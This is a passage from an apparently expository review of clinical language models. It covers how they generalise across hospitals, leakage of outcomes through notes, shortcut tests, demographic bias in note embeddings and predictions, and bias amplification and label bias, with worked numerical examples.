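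Copying can also create a spurious correlation. Steinkamp and colleagues found more duplication in longer records, and patients with long records are often sicker, so repetition may predict a bad outcome. But how much staff copy also depends on software and local habits. If a model trained on notes from 2015 had been used in 2020, the new notes would have contained far more repetition, even if the patients were equally ill.

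Deduplication is therefore a sensible default, though the model may lose a real signal if a problem appears in every note because the patient still has it. Developers can also deduplicate the text used for pretraining. *Clinical Text Deduplication Practices for Efficient Pretraining and Improved Clinical Tasks* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2023) found that this made pretraining more efficient and did not harm later classification.

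### Accuracy in other hospitals and patient groups

In *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested how well one model, ClinicLLM, worked across four hospitals in the same system. They started from NYUTron's pretrained weights and fine-tuned the model to predict 30-day readmission from the history and physical examination notes that doctors write at admission. The main test used new patients from the second half of 2021, after the training period.

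The AUC for all hospitals together was 0.736, but it ranged from 0.746 at the largest hospital to 0.512, almost chance, at the smallest. It was lower for patients over 60 (0.648) than for those aged 18 to 35 (0.808), and for patients with government insurance (0.652) than for those with private insurance (0.764). It fell from 0.748 for patients with the fewest other illnesses to 0.581 for those with the most. It was similar for Black (0.717) and white (0.727) patients.

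Some of the gaps in model performance between patient groups may have little to do with spurious correlations. Age and other illnesses help a model rank patients across the whole population, but they vary much less among elderly people with many illnesses, so those patients are harder to rank against one another.

Rahman and colleagues examined several explanations for the differences between hospitals. The two smallest hospitals supplied only 4,502 and 3,451 of the fine-tuning notes, and more notes generally helped. But when they used equal numbers of notes from the two largest hospitals, one still had a higher AUC, so sample size does not fully explain the differences.

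They also measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss on hidden words and is higher for less predictable text. Median perplexity on the later notes was between 2.97 and 3.07 at all four hospitals, so unfamiliar language is unlikely to explain the failure at the smallest hospital.

Rahman and colleagues sorted the notes into four clusters by their embeddings. Patients' age, the number of other illnesses and the length of the note best distinguished the clusters. They conclude that these factors affect how well the model generalises. However, the analysis shows only which notes resemble each other, not where the model made errors. The clusters were also spread fairly evenly across the hospitals, so they can't explain much of the difference between the hospitals.

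The drop in AUC over time is a stronger clue. At the smallest hospital, the AUC was 0.709 on random held-out notes from the training period but 0.512 on later patients. The model had apparently learned something about that hospital that stopped being useful, as a spurious correlation would. But the random test may have included other notes about patients in the training data, and the later test at such a small hospital probably had few readmissions.

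The researchers then tried to improve the model by fine-tuning it on each hospital's own notes alone, on similar notes from other hospitals, or separately on each cluster. The table gives the AUC on later patients.

| Hospital | Own notes available | Trained on all four | Own notes only | Similar notes | By cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | – | 0.700 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | – | 0.665 |
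| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.679 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

Local fine-tuning worked best overall, even though the smallest hospital's model was trained on about 2% as many notes as the joint model. It also improved calibration at three hospitals, but an AUC of 0.572 is still too low to be very useful. Borrowing similar notes raised the AUC at the two small hospitals by about 0.04 on random held-out notes but lowered it on later patients. A developer who used only a random split would therefore have picked the wrong remedy.

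The pretrained encoder seems to transfer better than the finished predictor. In *Clinically relevant pretraining is all you need*, Bear Don't Walk, Sun and colleagues (2021) continued pretraining a biomedical BERT model separately on three collections of equal size: intensive care notes from Boston, intensive care notes from Columbia University's hospital in New York, and general notes from Columbia. The three resulting models did about equally well at assigning diagnosis codes and social characteristics to notes from both hospitals.

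But the researchers fine-tuned each model on labelled notes from the hospital where they tested it. This matters because some clues are specific to one area. For instance, they point out that a note may indicate homelessness only by naming a local shelter, and a model trained in another city would not have learned to link that name to homelessness.

### Notes that already record the outcome

Leakage occurs when a model's input contains information that would not be available when a real prediction is made, or that already implies the answer. An obvious example is a discharge summary stating that the patient died. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) describes a less obvious one. If a doctor writes down a suspected diagnosis on the first day, a model that appears to predict the final diagnosis may only be repeating the doctor's suspicion.

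Comfort-only care, in which staff treat pain and distress but no longer try to prolong life, is an important example. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die in hospital, and "comfort care only" appears in the notes of 60 of them and of five survivors. A model that flags every patient with this phrase finds 60% of the deaths, and 92% of its flags are correct. But if the model has to make its prediction after 48 hours, when staff have written the phrase for only 15 of the patients who will die, it finds only 15% of the deaths. Most of its apparent performance came from decisions that doctors made after 48 hours, when they already expected the patient to die.

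Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after discharge. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models for predicting outcomes during the same hospital stay used these codes as inputs. They then trained models on the codes of 180,640 patients. The models predicted death in hospital with high accuracy, but the most important codes included brain death and palliative care, which arrive too late to be useful. A developer who trains a model on notes from the whole stay risks the same error.

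The obvious remedy is to use only data from an early period. Sainsbury and colleagues used only coded events from the first 48 hours in intensive care, which excludes later comfort care orders and decisions to withdraw treatment. The same rule is easy to apply to notes if each one has a reliable time of writing.

A time limit doesn't solve the whole problem, because staff sometimes choose comfort care on the first day. The model can then legitimately use the phrase, but doctors learn nothing new from a high risk score. *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Mortality Prediction* presents a model built from notes to select patients with dementia for earlier palliative care. The most important topic for predicting death within two years consisted of words such as "hospice", "comfort" and "palliative". The model may therefore have partly identified patients whose doctors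 were already considering palliative care.

Developers can check how much a model depends on such decisions by removing them from its inputs. *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease* did this with structured data, leaving out palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Discrimination decreased, but the AUC was still 0.806 for logistic regression and 0.811 for XGBoost, with respiratory failure and sepsis among the main predictors. The study recommends the reduced model for deciding early treatment and the full one for planning resources and discussing patients' goals. This seems right, since a hospital can use decisions doctors have already made to estimate how many beds it will need.

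### Recent tests for shortcuts

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, corrected a single false alarm and also measured how suppressing artefact features affects overall accuracy. They used 49,832 intensive care discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, about 1,830 of them from patients who died within 30 days of discharge. They suppressed every feature that a language model had classified, in three separate runs, as an artefact of formatting or de-identification with no relation to mortality.

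Suppression raised the AUC of one configuration of Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the artefacts from the text before training, which is much simpler, gave 0.855. The results were less consistent for Clinical-Longformer, which accepts longer notes. Suppression raised its AUC from 0.867 to 0.874 in one configuration and lowered it slightly in another, while deletion lowered it in both.

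The improvement shows that the artefacts were making ClinicalBERT's predictions worse, but it is weak evidence about shortcuts that work in MIMIC and fail elsewhere. A spurious correlation that held throughout MIMIC would have helped on the MIMIC test notes, so removing it should have lowered the AUC. The encoder had probably overfitted to chance patterns in the formatting, which is easy with so few deaths. Mu and Chen acknowledge that the method needs testing at other institutions and that some suppressed features may carry valid clinical information.

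In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 uses a patient's gender as a shortcut for identifying diseases. They asked it whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, and ran every question twice, changing only the word for the patient's gender in the prompt. The two answers should have matched because the summary was the same, but they differed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and most often for hypertension. Some of these changes may reflect confusion, because one of the two prompts would contradict any "he" or "she" in the summary.

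The correction compares the model's preference for "yes" or "no" in an early layer with its preference in the last layer. It then reinforces the preference, opposes it or leaves the answer alone, depending on whether the preference has grown, stayed about the same or reversed. This corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0%. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the wrong answers but made almost half of the right ones wrong.

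The correction requires a model that answers in words, so it would not work on a frozen embedding with a separate predictor. The test would work there, and developers could use it for template headings and pasted paragraphs as well as gender words and racial cues. They could also test mentions of smoking, since *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) examines whether models wrongly infer drug use from such cues. The test does not require data from a second hospital or patient outcomes.

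## Differences between patient groups in the model and its predictions

If swapping a gender word changes a model's answer, the model does not necessarily miss more illness in women than in men. Zhang and colleagues tested for both problems in 2020, in what is still the most detailed study of bias in frozen note embeddings. They continued training SciBERT, an encoder for scientific articles, on the notes in MIMIC-III rather than using either of the ClinicalBERT models, which let them compare the model before and after it had learned from clinical text.

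### Guessing a patient's gender from a diagnosis

One of their tests has the model fill in a hidden word, which is the task BERT-type models are trained on. They wrote sentences based on real notes, such as "this is a 82 yo ___ with a discharge diagnosis of htn" ("yo" means "year-old" and "htn" means hypertension, or high blood pressure). The model then gives a probability for each word that could fill the gap.

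A high probability for "man" wouldn't prove much, since the model may favour that word in any sentence of this kind. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a score that corrects for this. It compares the probability of "man" when the diagnosis is visible with its probability when the diagnosis is hidden too:

score(man) = log [ p(man | diagnosis visible) / p(man | diagnosis hidden) ]

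With invented probabilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Word | Diagnosis hidden | Diagnosis visible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.40 | 0.62 | log(0.62 / 0.40) = 0.44 |
| woman | 0.31 | 0.21 | log(0.21 / 0.31) = −0.39 |

The difference between the scores is 0.83, so "htn" multiplied the odds of "man" over "woman" by about 2.3. The scores are close to Zhang and colleagues' real averages for hypertension, 0.44 for male words and −0.40 for female words.

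The next table gives the male score minus the female score for each of the eight topics, so a positive number means the topic made male words relatively more likely. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Topic | SciBERT | After training on clinical notes | Share of men among MIMIC-III patients with the topic in their notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | −0.11 | 0.54* | 57% |
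| Heart disease | −0.13* | 0.62* | 59% |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | 1.07* | 56% |
| Do-not-resuscitate orders | 0.04 | 0.72* | 52% |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | 57% |
| HIV | −0.19 | 1.86* | 65% |
| Hypertension | −0.02 | 0.84* | 56% |
| Mental illness | −0.25* | 0.35* | 48% |

Two of the eight differences were significant before the clinical training and seven after it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the gender balance of the notes. They single out hypertension, which is about equally common in American men and women but appears more often in men's discharge notes in MIMIC-III. The model had apparently learned a link between hypertension and men that reflects which patients were in the hospital.

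This explanation is incomplete. Men make up about 56% of the patients in the group's prediction cohorts, so their 56% share for hypertension means that it was about as common in men as in women. In the largest cohort, about 40% of men and 42% of women had a billing code for hypertension (the appendix seems to have its male and female columns swapped, since the overall rate matches only if they are switched). The explanation fits mental illness even less well, because most of the patients concerned were women and the model still favoured male words. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) likewise reports that most of the significant associations in Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT contradict the distributions in MIMIC-III.

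The significance tests are also easier to pass than they look, because each topic had between 256 and 18,000 sentences, many of them presumably small variations on the same few patterns. Even a slight preference can therefore be statistically significant. It is also unclear how much the preferences measured by these scores affect what a model does with real text. When Kurita and colleagues compared their scores with a model's tendency to decide that a female pronoun referred to nobody named in the sentence, the correlation was only 0.21.

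### Three measures of a gap

Zhang and colleagues' other test is closer to clinical use. They froze the encoder and trained small neural networks on its vectors for 57 tasks. One task was to predict death in hospital. The other 56 were to predict each of 28 disease labels, such as pneumonia or "any chronic disease", once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. They then compared the results between patient groups defined by gender, language, ethnicity and insurance.

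They used three measures of the difference between two groups. TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, TN and FN are the numbers of true and false negatives, and N is the size of the group.

- Parity gap: (TP₁ + FP₁)/N₁ − (TP₂ + FP₂)/N₂, the difference in the share of patients flagged
- Recall gap: TP₁/(TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂/(TP₂ + FN₂), the difference in the share of true cases found
- Specificity gap: TN₁/(TN₁ + FP₁) − TN₂/(TN₂ + FP₂), the difference in the share of patients without the disease whom the model correctly leaves unflagged

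A parity gap is often not a fault in the model. In the largest cohort, about 38% of men and 26% of women had a code for coronary heart disease, so a perfect model would have a parity gap of 12 percentage points and no gap in recall or specificity. Zhang and colleagues give most weight to recall because they consider a missed illness usually more harmful than a false alarm.

The table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a significant gap. The number in brackets counts the gaps that favoured the named group, where the model flagged more of its patients (parity), found more of its true cases (recall) or raised fewer false alarms (specificity). For ethnicity and insurance, the researchers compared each group with the group that differed from it most. The last column shows how many recall gaps were still significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

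| Group | Recall | Parity | Specificity | Recall, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (8) | 25 (9) | 20 (16) | 6 |
| English speakers | 7 (2) | 17 (2) | 9 (8) | 1 |
| White | 4 (3) | 22 (18) | 12 (2) | 0 |
| Black | 5 (1) | 18 (13) | 11 (2) | 2 |
| Hispanic | 7 (0) | 18 (0) | 20 (20) | 7 |
| Asian | 8 (5) | 7 (7) | 8 (4) | 6 |
| Other ethnicity | 10 (0) | 8 (0) | 9 (9) | 10 |
| Medicare | 33 (28) | 51 (47) | 48 (3) | 35 |
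| Medicaid | 20 (4) | 31 (6) | 30 (25) | 19 |
| Private insurance | 15 (1) | 41 (1) | 40 (39) | 12 |

Zhang and colleagues say that the gaps often favour the majority. For recall, this holds for men, white patients and people on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for those over 65. But five of the seven recall gaps by language favoured patients who did not speak English, and Asian patients had higher recall in five of their eight comparisons. Hispanic patients had the clearest disadvantage of any ethnic group apart from the mixed "other" category. None of their seven recall gaps favoured them, and all seven remained statistically significant after the correction.

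### What else could produce the gaps

With 57 tasks and a 5% error rate, chance would produce about three significant results per comparison, and picking the most different group each time would raise that number. The four recall gaps for white patients and five for Black patients are therefore weak evidence. Even the corrected counts are approximate, because the count for Medicare rises from 33 to 35 after correction, although a correction of this kind can only remove significant results. The tasks also overlap heavily, and a few models predicted little better than chance, such as the one that predicted a group of respiratory diseases from the first note with an AUC of 0.56.

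The larger numbers for insurance need a different explanation. The model had higher recall and lower specificity for Medicare patients than for privately insured patients. A model can produce this pattern just because one group is sicker, without treating anyone differently. Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 60% or 20%, both perfectly accurate, and the hospital flags everyone above 50%.

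| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 60% risk | 50 | 20 |
| Patients at 20% risk | 50 | 80 |
| True cases | 40 | 28 |
| True cases flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Recall | 75% | 43% |
| Specificity | 67% | 89% |

The recall gap is 32 points, even though patients with the same score always have the same real risk. Most of the Medicare gaps may be of this kind, because Medicare patients are mainly old.

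The labels for every task except death come from billing codes, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong or biased. If doctors overlook heart disease in women, as earlier research they cite suggests, some women who have it will have no code. Flagging one of these women would count as a false positive, and missing her would not count as an error. Measured recall could then look equal for men and women even if actual recall differed widely.

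The study also didn't compare its model with a simpler one. Word counts from the same notes might have produced the same gaps, or larger ones, so the results can't show that embeddings caused them. *Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) analysed 1.8 million critical care notes and found that physicians wrote more about emotions for women than for men, and less about pain for Black and Asian patients than for white ones. Any method that uses such notes starts with different information about each group.

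Some of the unevenness may come from the severity scores that the networks also received, including SOFA, rather than from the text. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* tested SOFA's successor, which uses no notes, on MIMIC-IV. Its AUC was 0.77 for English speakers and 0.73 for others. By insurance, it was 0.73 for Medicare patients and 0.82 for Medicaid patients. Medicare patients do worst on AUC here but best on recall in Zhang and colleagues' results, so the choice of measure can change which group appears disadvantaged.

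The study shows that a model can have good average accuracy and still have unequal error rates across patient groups. A hospital would have to deal with those errors whatever their source, but the study can't show how much of the inequality the encoder added.

### Training an encoder to hide gender

Zhang and colleagues then tried to remove gender from the embeddings by adversarial debiasing. During pretraining, a second network, called a discriminator, tries to guess the patient's gender from the vector of the CLS token. The discriminator learns to guess better, while the encoder learns to make guessing harder. The encoder minimises

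L = L_words + L_next − λ L_gender

where L_words and L_next are the usual losses for hidden words and for consecutive text, L_gender is the discriminator's loss, and λ sets the balance between them (here 1). Because of the minus sign, a vector that gives away the patient's gender costs the encoder something, and it has to find another way to store the clinical information.

The treatment reduced accuracy only slightly, with the AUC for death in hospital falling from 0.867 to 0.860, but it also did little to improve fairness.

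| Significant gaps between men and women | Recall | Parity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 13 | 25 | 20 |
| Debiased encoder | 9 | 25 | 20 |

Even the fall from 13 to 9 may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the procedure for other characteristics, the number of recall gaps stayed at 7 for language, rose from 5 to 7 for Black patients, and fell from 20 to 16 for Medicaid patients.

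The vectors also still contained information about gender. A new network trained on the finished embeddings could predict it with an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.917 before adversarial training. The encoder only has to keep its own discriminator from predicting gender, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that their three-layer discriminator was too weak for BERT. There is probably also a simpler reason, which is that the discriminator used only the CLS vector from the last layer, while the predictors used those from the last four layers. Three quarters of the predictors' input was therefore never directly trained to hide gender.

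Removing every trace of gender from the vectors might not have been desirable. The model would then have to flag men and women at about the same rate, apart from any influence of the severity scores. Such parity is the wrong target for a disease that is more common in one gender.

Shivanna, Spannaus and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models*, tried a cruder method on a much larger scale. They trained a network (not a BERT model) on 3.5 million pathology reports, froze it, and used its 400-number embeddings to identify where in the body each cancer had started. Twelve of the 400 numbers ranked among the 50 most important both for this task and for predicting race, so they deleted those 12. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.07%, but the fairness gaps changed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

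One would expect this if information about race is spread over directions in the embedding and not stored in particular coordinates. Shivanna and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but they go further in their abstract and claim that the embeddings work without significant demographic bias. That is hard to accept, because they report an average recall gap between racial groups of about 52 percentage points. Much of the gap may be noise, since the average covers 70 cancer sites and some groups were tiny, but the result still doesn't support a claim of fairness.

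### Editing the patient in the note

These gaps are all between different people, who may also differ in how ill they are. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) avoided this problem by comparing predictions for edited versions of the same notes. It took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III, changed the stated gender, age or ethnicity, and left the rest unchanged, so any difference in the average prediction must come from the edit. The comparison needs no labels, so biased billing codes can't distort it, although the models were trained on such codes.

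Three BERT-type models fine-tuned on the same data had similar AUCs for death in hospital, from 0.826 for BioBERT to 0.843 for PubMedBERT. The third model, CORe, is BioBERT with extra pretraining on patient outcomes. The table gives the average predicted risk of death.

| Edit | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 11.9% | 23.9% | 33.5% |
| Male | 12.1% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| Transgender | 11.7% | 22.9% | 32.6% |
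| No ethnicity stated | 12.0% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| White | 11.9% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| African American | 11.6% | 23.9% | 32.9% |
| Hispanic | 11.8% | 23.7% | 33.1% |
| Asian | 11.8% | 23.8% | 33.0% |

The edits changed the average predicted risk by less than two percentage points. The choice of model changed it far more. PubMedBERT's average is almost three times BioBERT's for the same patients, so at least one of the two models must be badly calibrated.

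All three models predicted lower risk for patients described as transgender than for any other gender group. The training data contained only seven such cases, and van Aken and colleagues think the predicted risk was low because most transgender patients in MIMIC-III were young. This pattern could cause harm if a hospital used one of these models for an elderly transgender patient.

The differences were larger for diagnoses. CORe and, to a lesser degree, BioBERT lowered the probability of many diseases when a note said "African American", which could lead staff to overlook those diseases. PubMedBERT raised the probability of hypertension and drug abuse instead. It was the most accurate of the three models and also the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity, so a developer who compared only AUCs would have chosen it without noticing this sensitivity. When the age in a note was edited, the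 models predicted a higher risk of abnormal heart rhythm at 73 than at 74, presumably because they treat the two numbers as unrelated words.

*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to eight large language models, which predicted death and length of stay from 1,001 admission notes without any training on patients with known outcomes. Changing the patient's age affected the predictions most. Changing gender or race had a smaller average effect but still changed the predicted category in up to 23% of cases. Most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white and Asian patients.

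The results for length of stay are hard to interpret, however. The models had to choose among four categories of equal size and were right between 23% and 31% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model with no real basis for its choice may switch categories after almost any change to the text.

### Whether the edit or the wording changed the answer

That objection applies to many tests of this kind, and Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, measured how serious it is. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. They then paraphrased one sentence in each question, leaving the gender alone, and the model changed 14.1% of its answers. The gender test alone would therefore have suggested a bias that may not exist.

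Their remedy is to compare every edit with a paraphrase that changes a similar share of the text. When they applied this to an earlier study of medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The method can still detect bias. It found a clear effect of gender when the task was to identify a person's occupation from a short biography.

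Van Aken and colleagues had no such control. Random changes would largely cancel out over 9,829 notes, so their averages are more reliable than a count of changed answers. But adding any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models, which suggests that the extra words had some effect regardless of the group they named. The earlier experiment in which "Black" lowered the predicted risk of death and "white" hardly changed it is more convincing because the sentence about white patients served as a control.

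Editing a demographic term also doesn't measure the effect of the rest of the note. Many other words reveal a patient's race even after redaction, and they can affect a model's predictions even when the word "Black" does not. A model can therefore have low sensitivity to an edit and still have a large recall gap between patient groups.

### Later gaps and attempts to close them

In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias*, Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025) found a gap between girls and boys that different base rates can't explain, which removes one of the doubts about Zhang and colleagues' results. Ive and colleagues fine-tuned a clinical encoder to predict anxiety from children's notes written before the diagnosis. They matched each child with anxiety to one of the same age and sex without it, so exactly half of the girls and half of the boys were cases.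 The model still missed a larger share of anxiety cases among girls than among boys, by an average of 9 percentage points over five age groups.

The boys' notes were about 500 words longer and came more often from specialist departments. The length can't have had much direct effect, because the model received only 1,000 tokens per child, but the content may have mattered. However, the model was weak, with 61% accuracy where guessing would give 50%, and its labels were again diagnosis codes.

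Ive and colleagues tried two remedies on the training notes. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral words slightly widened the gap; redaction has also worked poorly for race. Deleting the least informative fifth of the sentences narrowed the gap by 27% on average, but the results varied widely by age. Among five-year-olds the gap shrank from 13 points to 2, mainly because the model now missed 34% of the boys with anxiety, up from 24%, while the share of girls missed went from 37% to 36%. Among 15-year-olds the share of missed cases fell from 55% to 43% for girls and from 42% to 36% for boys, but false alarms became more common for both.

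The groups for which predictions are worst also vary from one model to the next. In Zhang and colleagues' study, recall was often higher for Asian patients than for others. In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025), most models performed worse for Asian patients than for any other racial group. On MIMIC-IV, the model with the highest AUC for every other racial group had an AUC of 0.50 for Asian patients, no better than chance. The highest AUC for the worst-off group was only 0.56, from a fine-tuned Llama model. A hospital therefore can't infer from published studies for which of its patients a new model will perform poorly.

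Some newer studies report better results than those from adversarial debiasing, though not on note embeddings. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model-Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting* (2025) changed only the prompt given to a language model that predicts death from structured data. The AUC rose from 0.806 to 0.873, and some gaps by sex and race shrank by more than 90%. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* corrected errors for combinations of race, ethnicity and sex, which Zhang and colleagues had left out. In MIMIC-IV, the share of missed cases in these subgroups fell by 11.3% with no change in AUC. At a second hospital it fell by 6.3%, and the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 4.5%.

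*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* warns that equalising error rates can create differences in other measures when a condition is more common in one group. In the example of older and younger patients, the hospital could also flag 45 of the 80 younger patients whose risk is 20%. This would raise recall for younger patients from 43% to 75%, the same as for older patients, but only about a third of the flags for younger patients would be correct, compared with 60% for older patients.

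## When a model amplifies bias and when it only reproduces it

To test whether a model has amplified a difference in its training data, researchers have to measure that difference in both the training data and the model's output. A recall gap between two groups isn't enough, because recall doesn't depend on how large the difference in the training data was. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) makes this point about four common fairness measures, including gaps in recall and in false alarms. Hardly anyone has run this test on models that use clinical notes.

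### Reproducing, weakening, amplifying and reversing

Suppose doctors treated 60% of the patients in group A and 40% of those in group B, a difference of 20 percentage points. A model trained on their decisions might recommend treatment at any of these rates:

| What the model does | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) | Gap minus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the difference | 60% | 40% | 20 | 0 |
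| Weakens it | 55% | 45% | 10 | −10 |
| Amplifies it | 70% | 30% | 40 | +20 |
| Reverses it | 35% | 65% | −30 | −50 |

The last column gives the gap in the output minus the gap in the data, a common measure of amplification. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) uses it to study how automated scoring of test answers treats English language learners. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) uses a related measure and points out that a score of zero means only that the predictions are as biased as the data, not that the model is unbiased.

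Subtraction is misleading when the model reverses the direction of the bias. The −50 in the table would count as a large reduction in the original bias, although the model now disadvantages group A more than the doctors disadvantaged group B. A study therefore has to report the direction of the gap as well as its size.

### How a cut-off widens a gap

Suppose a patient's group is the only information in the notes that helps predict treatment. A well-calibrated model then gives everyone in group A a score of 60% and everyone in group B a score of 40%, matching the rates at which the two groups were treated. If the hospital recommends treatment only for patients who score above 50%, everyone in group A gets a recommendation and no one in group B does. This cut-off widens the gap between the groups from 20 percentage points to 100, even though the scores are well calibrated.

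Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a more extreme example from hiring, in which rates of 51% for men and 49% for women become 100% and 0%. They separate the inherited difference from the one the cut-off adds by calculating, for each person,

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

where S is the score, t is the cut-off, and 1(S ≥ t) is 1 if the score reaches the cut-off and 0 if it doesn't. In the treatment example, M is 0.40 for group A and −0.40 for group B. The cut-off therefore adds 80 points to the 20 that were already in the data. It can also remove a gap. With a cut-off of 30% the model would recommend treatment for everyone, and with one of 70% for no one.

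Real notes contain more than group membership, so the effect is usually smaller. In the previous section's example of older and younger patients, 40% of the older group and 28% of the younger group had the disease, but the hospital flagged 50% and 20%. The gap grew from 12 points to 30. The number of patients flagged equals the number of true cases plus false positives minus false negatives, so

added gap = (FP₁ − FN₁)/N₁ − (FP₂ − FN₂)/N₂

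This is (20 − 10)/100 for the older patients and (8 − 16)/100 for the younger ones, which gives 10 + 8 = 18 points. This kind of amplification comes from the decision rule, so a model built on word counts or named features instead of an embedding would produce it too.

Reducing bias amplification in a model's scores may not remove it from the model's decisions. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020), a study outside medicine, reduced average amplification in a model's probabilities from 0.032 to about zero (−0.005), but amplification in its top predictions fell only from 0.097 to 0.067. A hospital should therefore check its list of flagged patients as well as the average scores.

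### When training amplifies a difference

Hall and colleagues studied amplification in a controlled experiment. They inverted some of the pictures in standard image collections to create two artificial groups, and varied how strongly group membership correlated with the label. The models didn't amplify the difference between groups when the groups had equal rates, but consistently did when the correlation was partial. Very small and very large networks amplified it more than medium-sized ones. The training setting with the best accuracy wasn't the one with the least amplification, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may miss the fairer model.

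Amplification was strongest early in training if the group was easier to recognise than the class, but early training weakened the bias if the class was easier. If the same holds for clinical text, models may be more likely to amplify bias when predicting readmission than when predicting death. In MIMIC notes, models predict death about as well as simple classifiers predict race from redacted text, but they predict readmission less well.

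This is speculative, because a network can recognise an inverted picture almost perfectly, while race is much harder to infer from a redacted note. Hall and colleagues suspect that imperfect recognition explains the one setting in which their models weakened a very strong bias. That explanation fits the simulated treatment decisions based on redacted nursing notes, where the gap shrank to about a third of its original size.

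### Label bias

The examples so far assume that the training data record the quantity that matters. Label bias occurs when the recorded outcome mismeasures what the model is supposed to predict, and the error differs between groups. Suppose half of the patients in each of two groups have heart disease, but doctors test one group less often, so 35% of that group has a diagnosis code, compared with 50% of the other. A model that predicts the codes perfectly has an amplification score of zero, yet it misses 30% of the ill patients in the undertested group. TechTarget quotes the computer scientist Jenna Wiens warning that systematic undertesting builds bias into a model in this way.

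The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. It used insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital.

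| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the programme, and at that score Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, because they cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Possible causes of this difference in cost include barriers to care and lower trust in doctors. In a simulated programme that treated equally ill patients alike, the share of Black patients among those who qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

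They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Doctors who reviewed the original algorithm's suggestions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each level of risk.

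The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data. It then worked with Obermeyer and colleagues on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

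The algorithm reproduced a difference in its training labels without amplifying it, but it understated the needs of Black patients relative to how ill they were. The study used claims data, not notes, but replacing the claims with embeddings would not fix a bad label. Readmission is a doubtful label too, because people on low incomes more often use several institutions, and one hospital's records may miss their readmissions elsewhere. Death is a safer label because records miss fewer deaths, though it still depends partly on the treatment patients received.

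### Feedback

A model can also change the data used to train its successor. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model feedback loop, in which earlier predictions determine which cases enter the data. For example, a bank learns about repayment only from people it lent to. In an outcome feedback loop, a decision based on the prediction changes the outcome.

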